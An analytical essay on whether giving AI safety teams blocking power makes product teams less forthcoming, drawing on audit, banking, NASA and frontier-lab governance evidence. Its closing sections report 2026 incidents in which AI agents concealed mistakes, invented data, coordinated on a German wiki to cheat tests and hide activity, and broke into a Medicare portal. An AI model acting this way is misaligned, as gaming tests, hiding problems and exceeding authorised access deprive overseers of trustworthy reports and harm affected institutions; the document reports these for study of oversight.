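Ethics staff who depend on goodwill also censor themselves. One told Ali and colleagues that she had to ask engineers for things but couldn't ask too often. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. An advisory team may therefore hear less because it is too cautious about asking, a drawback that people who favour a friendly team tend to overlook.

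Ethics workers also had their own careers to think about. One former ethics worker called it "a risky thing" to be very loud about slowing a product down, because the company's procedures didn't provide for it. Such staff may learn of a problem and not report it further, so a company can lose information even after the product team has disclosed it.

### What happened when answering became compulsory

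Required reviews offer a better test of the two explanations. If product teams stay silent mainly out of fear, a required review should make them more guarded. If they stay silent because safety work is nobody's goal, a review should lead them to share more, because it makes safety a condition of the launch everyone wants.

The interviews mostly support the second explanation. At companies where the release review was optional at first, ethics staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders. One company added the AI review to the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that every release already had to pass. Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore describe reviews as affecting whether teams look for problems,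 as well as what they hand over.

Product teams weren't always candid in the files. Senior leaders who read the files sometimes pointed out results that the team might have cherry-picked. Milgrom's model of a salesman with too much evidence would predict such cherry-picking, which makes a completed form weak proof that a team has been open.

A data scientist in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues was on a team that had developed fairness checklists, which the company repeatedly rejected. The company already required product teams to answer ten privacy questions before any launch, so the data scientist's team added its fairness questions to that form. Product teams couldn't launch without completing the form, so nobody had to persuade them to answer. Afterwards, more and more people from other teams got in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness.

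In that company, voluntary contact increased after a form about fairness became compulsory, which is the opposite of what the claim about policing predicts. However, this is only one person's account of their own project, and a compulsory form is milder than a reviewer who can stop a launch over the answers.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with stronger rules, where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to approve any product that counted as a sensitive use. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement and thought it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. But they were ethics staff, and product teams might have described the committee differently.

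Legal requirements influenced product teams more than anything else. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports the same pattern across many studies, and also that companies often start preparing before a law takes effect.

Lawyers probably have the most power to police product teams in most companies, and ethics staff wanted them as allies. The interviews show what product teams did, but not whether they told ethics staff more once lawyers were involved. Product teams can obey a lawyer while becoming more careful about what they write down.

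Crises have a similar effect. During elections or public unrest, ethics staff gained more control over products, and one engineer found product teams more willing to work with them. The second position would predict this, but the product teams' own reputations were also at greater risk, so they may have wanted help protecting them.

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, only 14.2% of respondents had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as the engineer did with the email assistant. The odds of having done so were 14.4 times as high for people whose company had a policy on generative AI, after controls for company size and industry.

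The 14.4 figure compares odds, so it exaggerates the difference if read as likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14.4 times the odds would mean about 43% of people with a policy did, nearly nine times the share. The estimate also depends on only about 43 people who had done the testing. Careful companies may have both policies and tests, so the policy may not have caused the testing. Still, if most product staff never attack their own systems, a safety team may miss more information because tests were never run than because staff hid the results.

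Compulsion also narrows what product teams disclose, because a safety team that relies on the law for its power will mostly hear about what the law covers. One manager of fairness work told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it addressed no legal risk and clearly hurt the product. Another participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved the team to legal compliance. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and forms that satisfy a regulator without changing its products.

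Sometimes the safety team already had the information, and it made no difference. Staff working on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside had known about certain faults before release. The faults later made the news because nobody had prioritized fixing them. Some companies had built fairness measurements into the system engineers use to compare versions of a product, so the results appeared without anyone reporting them. One participant observed that getting people to act on the results was still a separate problem.

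### Asking the people who stay silent

Most of this evidence comes from the people who weren't given the information. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited only people who had worked on AI ethics, and about a dozen of them said they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. An ethics worker can report that a launch date was kept secret but can only guess why.

Safety teams also know only about the information that eventually reached them. If a product lead discussed a bad result in person and never wrote it down, no interview with the safety team will reveal it. These studies therefore miss the most successful withholding, which may have different causes from the kind that came to light.

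Safety staff also have a stake in the answer, because if product teams ignore them for lacking authority, the obvious remedy is to give them more. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop for people interested in responsible AI, one recommendation that emerged was to allow vetoes at several levels of a company. That may be good advice, but a workshop of product managers might instead have blamed reviewers who didn't understand deadlines.

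The most secretive companies are probably under-represented in this research. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Smith and colleagues, with funding from Google, did reach product managers, but asked them what helped or hindered responsible use of AI. They didn't ask what the managers told safety teams or left out.

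The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, the broadest of these sources, found that besides being a low priority, safety work suffered from severe understaffing, little time for proper tests, and resistance from leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worst at start-ups. The review sorts the obstacles into four groups (lack of knowledge, lack of organisational support, tools that don't fit the work, and difficulty involving outsiders) and doesn't list fear of the safety team among them.

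The 161 studies did not reveal this fear, which is some evidence against it. But researchers mostly asked practitioners what made responsible AI work difficult, and the answers would seldom include a product lead's private reasons for withholding information. Deng and colleagues call for more research on frontier AI companies and on roles including product managers. Only two of the studies are controlled experiments, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of a veto from the effect of a deadline.

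At the companies in these studies, the lack of a shared goal explains more of the product teams' silence than policing does, mainly because there was so little policing. It is still unknown how product teams would respond to a safety team that often blocks launches.

A company could test how the power to block affects reporting by giving its safety team that power over half of its product groups a year before the rest. Once faults came to light through users or test logs, it could count how many each group had already reported. Outside researchers could also ask the product leads, in confidence, about faults they had known of but not mentioned.

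## Whether close working relations bring candour or weaken independence

Most of the ethics teams in those interviews could not block a launch, so their experience is weak evidence of how people treat a reviewer who can do them real harm. Internal auditors often have that power, since a bad report sometimes gets a manager fired. The profession has also argued for decades about whether auditors should act as police or as partners, so research on them covers both approaches.

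Advocates of partnership expect a reviewer who works closely with a team to hear more from it, while critics expect the reviewer to become too lenient. Both could be right, and a company would then need to know which effect is larger.

### How audited staff see auditors

Churchill and Cooper (1965), in *A Field Study of Internal Auditing*, interviewed 52 people whose work auditors had checked. Almost 75% were neutral or positive about the auditors. But Bull (1983), in *A Training Seminar in Human Relations and a Personality Trait Study*, cites a questionnaire from the same research in which 58% of 26 people said an auditor was most like a policeman. Staff may therefore be able to think of a reviewer as police without much minding.

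In the early 1970s a researcher named Mints tested whether an auditor's manner made a difference. Bull describes laboratory projects in which groups worked under an observer who was friendly and helpful, neutral, or aloof and critical. The friendly observer improved the groups' completion times most. In field studies, Mints found that the more an auditor involved the audited staff in the work, the more readily the staff accepted the findings.

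But a product team can accept a safety team's findings without volunteering facts. The lead of the email assistant could agree to everything the safety team recommends and still not mention the leaked attachments.

Mints also listed what antagonised audited staff: coldness, smugness, fussing over trivial errors, and asking questions like a prosecutor. Auditors could drop all of these habits without losing authority, so some of the resentment that people blame on policing may come from these habits instead.

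However, auditors' manners may be hard to change. Bull gave personality tests to 94 internal auditors, who scored as more hostile, dominant and unsympathetic than the general population. Thirteen auditors then took a course in human relations, while 22 others read articles about it. The 13 described themselves as more considerate afterwards, but their supervisors noticed no clear change. When the 22 later took the course, their scores did not improve significantly.

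Recent opinions of auditors are harsher than those of 1965. For *An Adversary or an Ally?*, Grzesiak (2023) collected written answers from 953 audited staff and 1,161 internal auditors in Polish workplaces. Most of the audited staff had a low opinion of auditors, and some called them spies, snitches or corporate policemen. A minority saw them as trusted advisers, and one compared internal audit to having a doctor at hand.

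Grzesiak recruited people through LinkedIn and warns that they don't represent all audited staff. Nearly all of the 1,204 auditors she invited replied, but only 40% of the 2,500 audited staff did, and many refused to discuss internal audit. People who avoid talking to auditors may also have skipped the survey.

One respondent had worked with two auditors in turn. The first seemed like a firefighter who wanted to solve problems, while the second seemed to be looking for reasons to criticise. The two probably had the same formal powers and differed in how they used them.

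The survey did not ask staff what they had kept from auditors. One auditor thought hostile employees might be less likely to report suspicious activity. Grzesiak cites a 1994 work by Dittenhofer as evidence that some audited staff withhold information or try to manipulate the auditor's report, but this does not show how much more they would tell a friendlier auditor.

### When managers ignore a warning

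Managers sometimes continue a large software project after an auditor has told them it is failing, which researchers call the deaf effect. For *Partners or opponents*, Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) interviewed auditors about ten such cases. The auditors responded with three kinds of action, two of which matched the roles of inspector and consultant. Each kind immediately affected the auditor's relationship with the manager, and the relationship then followed one of three patterns until someone resolved the dispute.

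An earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016), describes what people did and said in eleven cases in the Netherlands, nine at financial companies and two in public transport.

All eleven auditors eventually went over the manager's head. This made the two sides more adversarial in six cases, made no difference in three, and brought them closer in two. Switching from formal to informal conversation brought the two sides closer in five of the six cases where someone tried it. Sending more evidence, which conscientious reviewers might prefer, improved the relationship in only two of eight cases and damaged it in three.

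One auditor had previously worked at a company where managers regarded auditors as partners and easily disregarded their warnings. At the auditor's new company, people could be fired for disregarding an audit. "We are respected as policemen here," the auditor said, and found this role much more effective. Even so, one manager there ignored severe findings until the auditor took them to top executives, who restructured the project and replaced both the project manager and the executive in charge.

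This is one person's comparison of two companies, and it concerns whether managers act on warnings, not whether they volunteer information. Still, it is some evidence against the view that partnership always works better.

Three other auditors thought of themselves as partners and were slow to realise that the manager did not. They kept offering details and explanations, which the manager took as more criticism. When one noticed that the manager had stopped answering his calls, he asked a colleague to ring, and the manager picked up within two seconds.

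Treating people warmly can also be a way of ignoring them. An auditor with serious concerns about an insurance project was thanked by its manager and invited to the risk director's prestigious office. The director listened kindly and asked to be kept informed. Nothing happened, and the auditor eventually concluded, "I was just talking to a wall." A safety team that judges its relations with product teams by how pleasant the meetings are could likewise fail to notice that its concerns are being ignored.

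Close cooperation led to some of the worst quarrels. In three cases, auditors had joined the daily work of a project, for example by making sure it had adequate security. Later they realised their job required them to report that the project should stop or change course. Managers who had thought of them as colleagues felt betrayed. One programme manager telephoned the auditor and threatened to ruin his career if he persisted.

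The partnership survived in four cases, where the auditors and managers had concentrated on what the company as a whole needed and avoided fighting over one project. Two of the audit directors had previously held strategy sessions with managers, where they talked through real and invented examples of risk-taking. In another case, a small group of directors met privately and agreed to discuss what to do next rather than why things had gone wrong.

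Sarens and Nuijten conclude that an auditor can succeed as a partner or as a policeman if both sides know which to expect. For a safety team, this would mean telling a product lead at the start which faults it will help to fix and which it will always report. The lead might still hide a fault that the team would report, but would be less likely to feel tricked.

All these accounts come from the auditors, who chose which cases to describe. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a bad relationship had made the managers unwilling to listen or had resulted from that unwillingness.

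### Pressure on the reviewer

Auditors who work inside a company also depend on it for their jobs. *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) reports on a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. In the survey, 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Some had been threatened with dismissal, while others lost staff or budget and understood this as a warning.

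The survey counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many heads of audit gave in. It also doesn't show that friendly auditors came under more pressure than strict ones. In follow-up interviews, some said that a good relationship had helped them resist, because they could explain to an executive they knew why the company needed an accurate report. On this evidence, knowing people well can protect a reviewer's independence, at least while those people stay in charge. The researchers were surprised by how quickly a company's climate could change when a new chief executive or board arrived.

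In the same survey, 32% of the heads of audit said they had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone. If a vice-president of an AI company used the safety team like this once, product engineers who heard about it would have good reason to tell the team nothing, however helpful its staff were. Independence from executives may therefore make people more willing to talk, a benefit missing from the first position, which treats independence mainly as a threat to disclosure.

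Capture is slower than pressure. A reviewer gradually adopts the interests of the people under review without being ordered to. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, shareholders choose how friendly the monitor is, and that stays fixed, but a safety engineer who eats lunch with a product team every day might become friendlier than anyone intended.

*An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014) reviews mixed evidence on whether closeness to a company makes its internal auditors more lenient. Bedard and Graham (2011) used records from large audit firms and found that internal staff typically rated weaknesses in a company's controls as less serious than the external auditors did. An experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues (2012) found that internal auditors were less lenient than external auditors, and that the more closely they identified with the company,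 the less lenient they were. Burt suspects this was because the company was fictional, so the participants had no real loyalty to it.

The records from real companies seem more convincing, but even they don't prove capture. Insiders may know that a weakness matters less than it appears to on paper, or they may have been protecting their employer. The ratings look the same either way, which makes it hard for a company to know whether its own safety team has become too lenient.

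Burt also mentions a 1989 study in which members of the Institute of Internal Auditors resisted threats to their objectivity. He proposes reminding auditors of their professional code before they rate a weakness. Safety staff in AI companies have no equally established profession, so they might get less such support.

### Risk managers in banks

Banks have had to decide how close their risk managers should be to the people who lend and trade. Anette Mikes studied risk staff at seven banks between 2001 and 2010 for *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011). Some risk departments focused on measuring risk. Others doubted that numbers could capture the most important risks, so they gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging problems.

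A department that measures risk can do much of its work with data the bank already records, but one that tries to foresee new problems needs people to mention worries that aren't in the data yet. Its work would therefore probably suffer more if they stopped talking. A safety team in an AI company needs both the recorded data and people's worries, since test logs contain little about what engineers suspect.

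Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo (2015) compared two British banks in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* At one, the risk managers made tools that colleagues elsewhere in the bank found useful, and kept adjusting them as they learned what those colleagues needed. They also stayed involved in explaining the results. They gained influence over important decisions, while risk managers at the other bank had much less success in getting their expertise used.

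A safety team could do something similar by building a good test for hidden instructions and giving it to every product team. The lead of the email assistant might run it because it saves work, and the safety team could see the results without asking.

However, a risk manager can have influence without being independent. One who keeps adjusting a tool to suit its users could end up with a tool that never shows them bad news. The comparison also covers only two banks, and it tracked the risk managers' influence, not how much people told them.

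### What NASA's safety staff lacked

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

NASA's safety staff attended meetings about Columbia's last flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and gave engineers no channel for dissent. By then NASA had run a confidential reporting system for pilots for over 25 years, but its own engineers struggled to get concerns to people who could act on them.

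The board thought the safety staff depended too much on the programmes they were supposed to check, which supplied much of their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules. This authority would control the technical requirements and decide whether a programme could depart from them.

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and dangerous systems, told a Senate committee in October 2003 that a safety organisation must be independent enough to challenge senior managers, but also involved in everyday decisions, informed about how people really work, and informative to those in charge. A safety group has to be involved in the work to know what to challenge, but without independence it will come under the same pressure to keep to the schedule as everyone else.

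The involvement Woods had in mind goes beyond advice and includes a good deal of power. His examples were setting technical standards, granting waivers from them, reviewing whether a mission was ready to fly, and deciding what counted as an anomaly. A safety team with these duties hears about problems because other people need its decisions. If the email assistant had to pass a test for hidden instructions, a product lead who wanted to launch with a 3% failure rate would have to ask for a waiver and explain why.

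This comes from studies of accidents and near misses, where it's easy to see afterwards which warning mattered. The studies did not test whether safety groups that are both involved and independent hear more than others.

### Changing who asks, and how

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in interviews. The most relevant ones vary who asks a question, how they ask it, or what words they use.

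In his thesis, Burt expects employees to tell an internal auditor more about weak controls than they would tell an external one, because people trust members of their own group. He also predicts that the gap will widen as the weakness becomes more serious. Employees may worry about getting into trouble whichever auditor they talk to, but with an external auditor they may also want to protect the company.

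If Burt is right, a safety team has an advantage over outside auditors and regulators whether or not it has a veto. But he points out that employees may see an internal auditor as an insider compared with someone from another company, and as an outsider compared with their own department. A product team may similarly see a safety team from another building as outsiders.

How an auditor asks may also affect the answer. *The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone* (Saiewitz and Kida, 2017) suggests that when an auditor's request draws an answer slanted in the company's favour, the client may then be less likely to accept a correction that lowers reported income. A badly handled question could therefore produce a slanted answer and also make the person who gave it harder to persuade.

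A survey in *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* suggests why meeting in person might help. Clients felt that email let them craft an answer more carefully to support their company's position. They saw in-person requests as more important and urgent, and expected the auditor to challenge an aggressive answer sooner. But they did not like the auditor any better in person. This counts against the idea that contact works through friendship, because its main advantage here seems to be that people find it harder to dodge the question.

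The American Accounting Association's *The Power of Words* summarises a study of how auditors can get clients to disclose more about fraud risk. The study tested asking about "questionable behavior" instead of fraud, and suggesting that other people commonly disclose such concerns. A safety team could do both. A product lead might answer "Did the assistant do anything odd in testing? Most teams find something" more fully than "Are there any safety failures to declare?"

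The auditor's power to act on an answer stays the same throughout this research, which shows that a safety team has several ways to improve what product teams tell it before it considers giving up any power. If a company replaced a strict team that works by email with a friendly one that visits in person, it might wrongly credit the change of role for improvements that came from the visits.

### Reviewers who work inside a product team

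Some arrangements aim for both closeness and independence. The most obvious is to embed a safety engineer in a product team but have the head of safety decide the engineer's pay and promotion. The engineer would attend the team's meetings, and so would almost certainly learn of a test in which an assistant forwarded private files to a stranger.

NASA adopted a version of this after the Columbia accident. Its "technical authorities" work alongside projects but are funded from outside them and can take disagreements up a separate chain of command. Serious accidents in human spaceflight are too rare to show whether this made flights safer.

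The Dutch audit cases suggest that an embedded engineer should avoid helping to build something they will later have to judge. The auditors who ran into trouble had taken responsibility for making part of the project work, rather than only observing it, and then had to report that the whole project should change or stop. A safety engineer who spent a month building the email assistant's filter would find it similarly hard to report that the filter doesn't work, and the product team would find the report harder to forgive. The company could have one person help with repairs and another judge the result, but this would need more staff, and the second person would know less about the product.

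How well a separate reporting line works also depends on the person who receives the reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Larry Rittenberg, one of the researchers behind the 2015 survey, sometimes blamed ineffective audit committees for the pressure on auditors. The heads of audit found it important to settle in advance what support the committee would give them. An embedded engineer would likewise need to know what support to expect from the head of safety before the first argument with a product lead.

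Career plans can also undo the arrangement. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Hoos, Messier and colleagues, in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, treat this practice and whom auditors report to as possible threats to auditors' objectivity. An embedded safety engineer who hopes to join the product team next year has a reason to please its lead, whoever they formally report to. A company could bar such moves for a year or two, but it might then struggle to recruit safety staff who understand products.

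Rotation limits capture by moving reviewers before they grow too attached to a team, but it also loses the knowledge and trust they have built up. The audited employee in Grzesiak's survey whose helpful auditor was replaced by a fault-finding one came to think worse of auditors in general. Time in the role also mattered in research on company boards, where independent directors without heavy monitoring duties made a clear difference only after more than a year of service. If a safety engineer needs most of a year to learn how a product works and whom to ask about it, a one-year rotation would remove them just as they became useful.

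Companies can also hire outside reviewers. Glover and colleagues (2008), cited by Burt, found that external auditors are more willing to rely on outsourced internal auditors than on in-house ones, because they consider the outsourced ones more objective. This is evidence of the outsourced auditors' reputation, not their accuracy. The Institute of Internal Auditors prefers in-house staff, who have more daily contact with the people they audit and so more chances to discover problems.

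An AI company might have embedded engineers follow the daily work and an outside reviewer re-check a random sample of their judgements. If the reviewer kept rating faults as more serious than the engineers had, that would be an early sign of capture, though the company would still have to find out whether the engineers had become too lenient or knew the product better.

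## How frontier AI companies route safety information, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

At frontier AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model, and safety staff mostly advise them. The companies' published rules are fairly clear about that, but much vaguer about what a research or product team has to tell the safety staff before that decision.

### Who can block a release

Anthropic comes close to giving a safety officer a veto. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the company's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and how well its precautions work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if the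 two disagree.

Anthropic's board of directors usually learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The company needs their approval in advance only if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then advises senior leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

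Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta described similar arrangements in frameworks published in February 2025. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body had to accept the safety case for a model with certain dangerous capabilities before its general release. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision on staff recommendations. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

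Executives now have more discretion than before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at set danger thresholds. With fewer fixed thresholds, decisions depend more on how executives judge the evidence they receive, and therefore on who gives it to them.

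Safety concerns do sometimes stop work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model development and slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. If policing makes teams more guarded, OpenAI's research teams should have become more guarded after the pause, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

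### What a research team has to hand over

The disclosures these policies require are mostly test results and formal risk assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the framework, each covered model goes through a set of tests before deployment, and the company documents the results.

Anthropic also has deadlines. For example, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when the company reaches that conclusion, and its governance rules set no date by which a researcher must mention an early suspicion.

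The email assistant's fault would probably fall outside these policies. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. The product lead would face only the ordinary release review, which companies publish much less about.

OpenAI handles incidents separately. Its framework lists several ways it might learn of them, including automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, and contact from regulators or the press. In September 2026 it added a procedure for model misbehaviour. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish a case within six business days if it needs no further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve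 other organisations will take longer. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leaders.

Employees may flag a case, but nothing in this account requires them to, and the deadlines have no effect on a case that nobody flags. Fast publication might also discourage some people from reporting, because an engineer who reports a mistake could read about it in the news a week later. That fear of publicity would make engineers just as reluctant to confide in a safety team that had no power.

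Staff also need to know whom to tell. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Whichever description is fairer, safety staff can lose the personal contacts they rely on when a company reorganises.

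### How staff report a breach of the policy

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported, and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. This seems useful because employees can ask without accusing anyone.

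OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns along with ordinary misconduct, and encourages staff to report something even if they aren't sure it counts. Managers have to pass on the concerns they hear. OpenAI forbids retaliation and runs an anonymous reporting line. Microsoft's 2025 framework let employees use the company's existing channels to report concerns, anonymously if they wished.

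These channels are more useful to someone who has seen a colleague break the rules than to someone who has made a mistake themselves. American pilots know in advance which of their own errors the FAA will not punish if they report them to NASA. An engineer who admits to skipping a test may be protected from retaliation and still not know whether the admission will count against them at the next promotion.

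The recipients of reports also differ. NASA had no power over pilots, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions. A research lead who wants to keep a launch on schedule might find that officer the hardest person in the company to confide in. The second recipient, an executive, partly solves this but may be just as intimidating.

### What the European code asks for

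The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers in more detail how people inside a company should behave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories of its safety chapter agree to make particular people responsible for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance. This division of responsibilities is close to the three lines model.

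They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and risk assessors with enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. Other examples are anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to, and reporting channels that people actually use. The last of these fits Edmondson's finding that more open hospital units had more detected errors.

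A company could get some evidence of whether policing reduces disclosure by running such a survey before and after giving its safety team a new power. But the survey would measure only what people say they would do, and the company probably wouldn't publish the results.

### Meta's questionnaire

Meta's product reviews rely heavily on what product teams choose to write down. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments. Human reviewers had done most of this work for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch.

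Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. According to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who ran responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

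Disclosure is in a sense compulsory, because a team has to complete the form. But the team largely decides how much effort and candour to put into its answers, and the quality of the decision depends on them. If asked on the form whether the product follows instructions from strangers, the lead of the email assistant might honestly answer no, since nobody designed it to. A human reviewer might have asked how the team knew. Teams could also learn, without intending to deceive, which answers get instant approval and which lead to questions from a reviewer.

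The change also meant that most reviews no longer had a person policing the team. Teams' answers should have become franker if they had said little mainly because they feared or resented the reviewers, and shorter if they had said little because the work was nobody's priority. Meta could find out which happened by comparing old forms with new ones and checking both against faults that emerged after launch, but it has not published such a comparison.

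### Two launches that overseers heard about late

Two older cases involve overseers with real power. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their shared technology. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an early form of GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but confirmed Kokotajlo's account after the article appeared.

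The other case concerns OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and later did. Helen Toner, a former board member, said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the board learned of it on Twitter. She saw this as part of a pattern in which Altman withheld information from the board.

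In both cases the overseers were uninformed, but the evidence doesn't establish why. People may have avoided an overseer who might say no, but more ordinary explanations fit equally well. Microsoft's staff may have thought a small regional test didn't need approval. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on technology that was already available, and hardly anyone there expected it to become famous.

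### OpenAI's published cases

In 2026 OpenAI published an unusual amount about its own failures. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Most dated from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the four cases it disclosed in October as critical, yet it didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

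The earliest of the six cases OpenAI had published in September was about 11 months old by then. In several of the six, the models themselves hid problems. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Others left notes for their future selves on how to cover up cheating. A safety team can therefore miss a problem even if every engineer is candid, because the engineers may not know about it either.

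OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because it had lacked adequate security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. A company has an obvious interest in giving these explanations rather than blaming secretive staff, but neither has anything to do with how strict OpenAI's safety team was.

According to Axios, every major AI company had reported recent cyber incidents by August, so the number of cases at OpenAI doesn't make it the most dangerous company. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection.

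### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay began in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

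The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from them, in Australian time:

- 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after looking back over billions of evaluation and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public.
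- 11 September: the agency's security staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a weakness.

The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it to the agency. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach during the first period, so nobody could have withheld it from a safety team, and a friendlier team would not have learned of it sooner.

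During the second period, the company's security team had the information, but the company took four weeks to tell anyone outside. Staff may have been checking the evidence, waiting for lawyers, working through other cases from the same review or putting off an embarrassing email. The dates don't show which of these happened. Albanese criticised OpenAI's slow response, but that criticism isn't evidence that its engineers were afraid of their safety colleagues.

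Even voluntary disclosure went astray when OpenAI offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, but sent the offer to an address that staff checked once a day. A safety team could similarly miss a fault that an engineer mentions in a busy chat channel two weeks before launch, and the engineer could later say truthfully that they had told the team.

### The German wiki

In a second case, staff apparently knew what was happening, and the company said nothing in public. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming, as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding what they were doing. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The activity stopped abruptly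 after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, only after Reuters had reported it. The company had known for weeks but kept it secret during the fallout from another incident, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Nolan's summary of the Reuters report.

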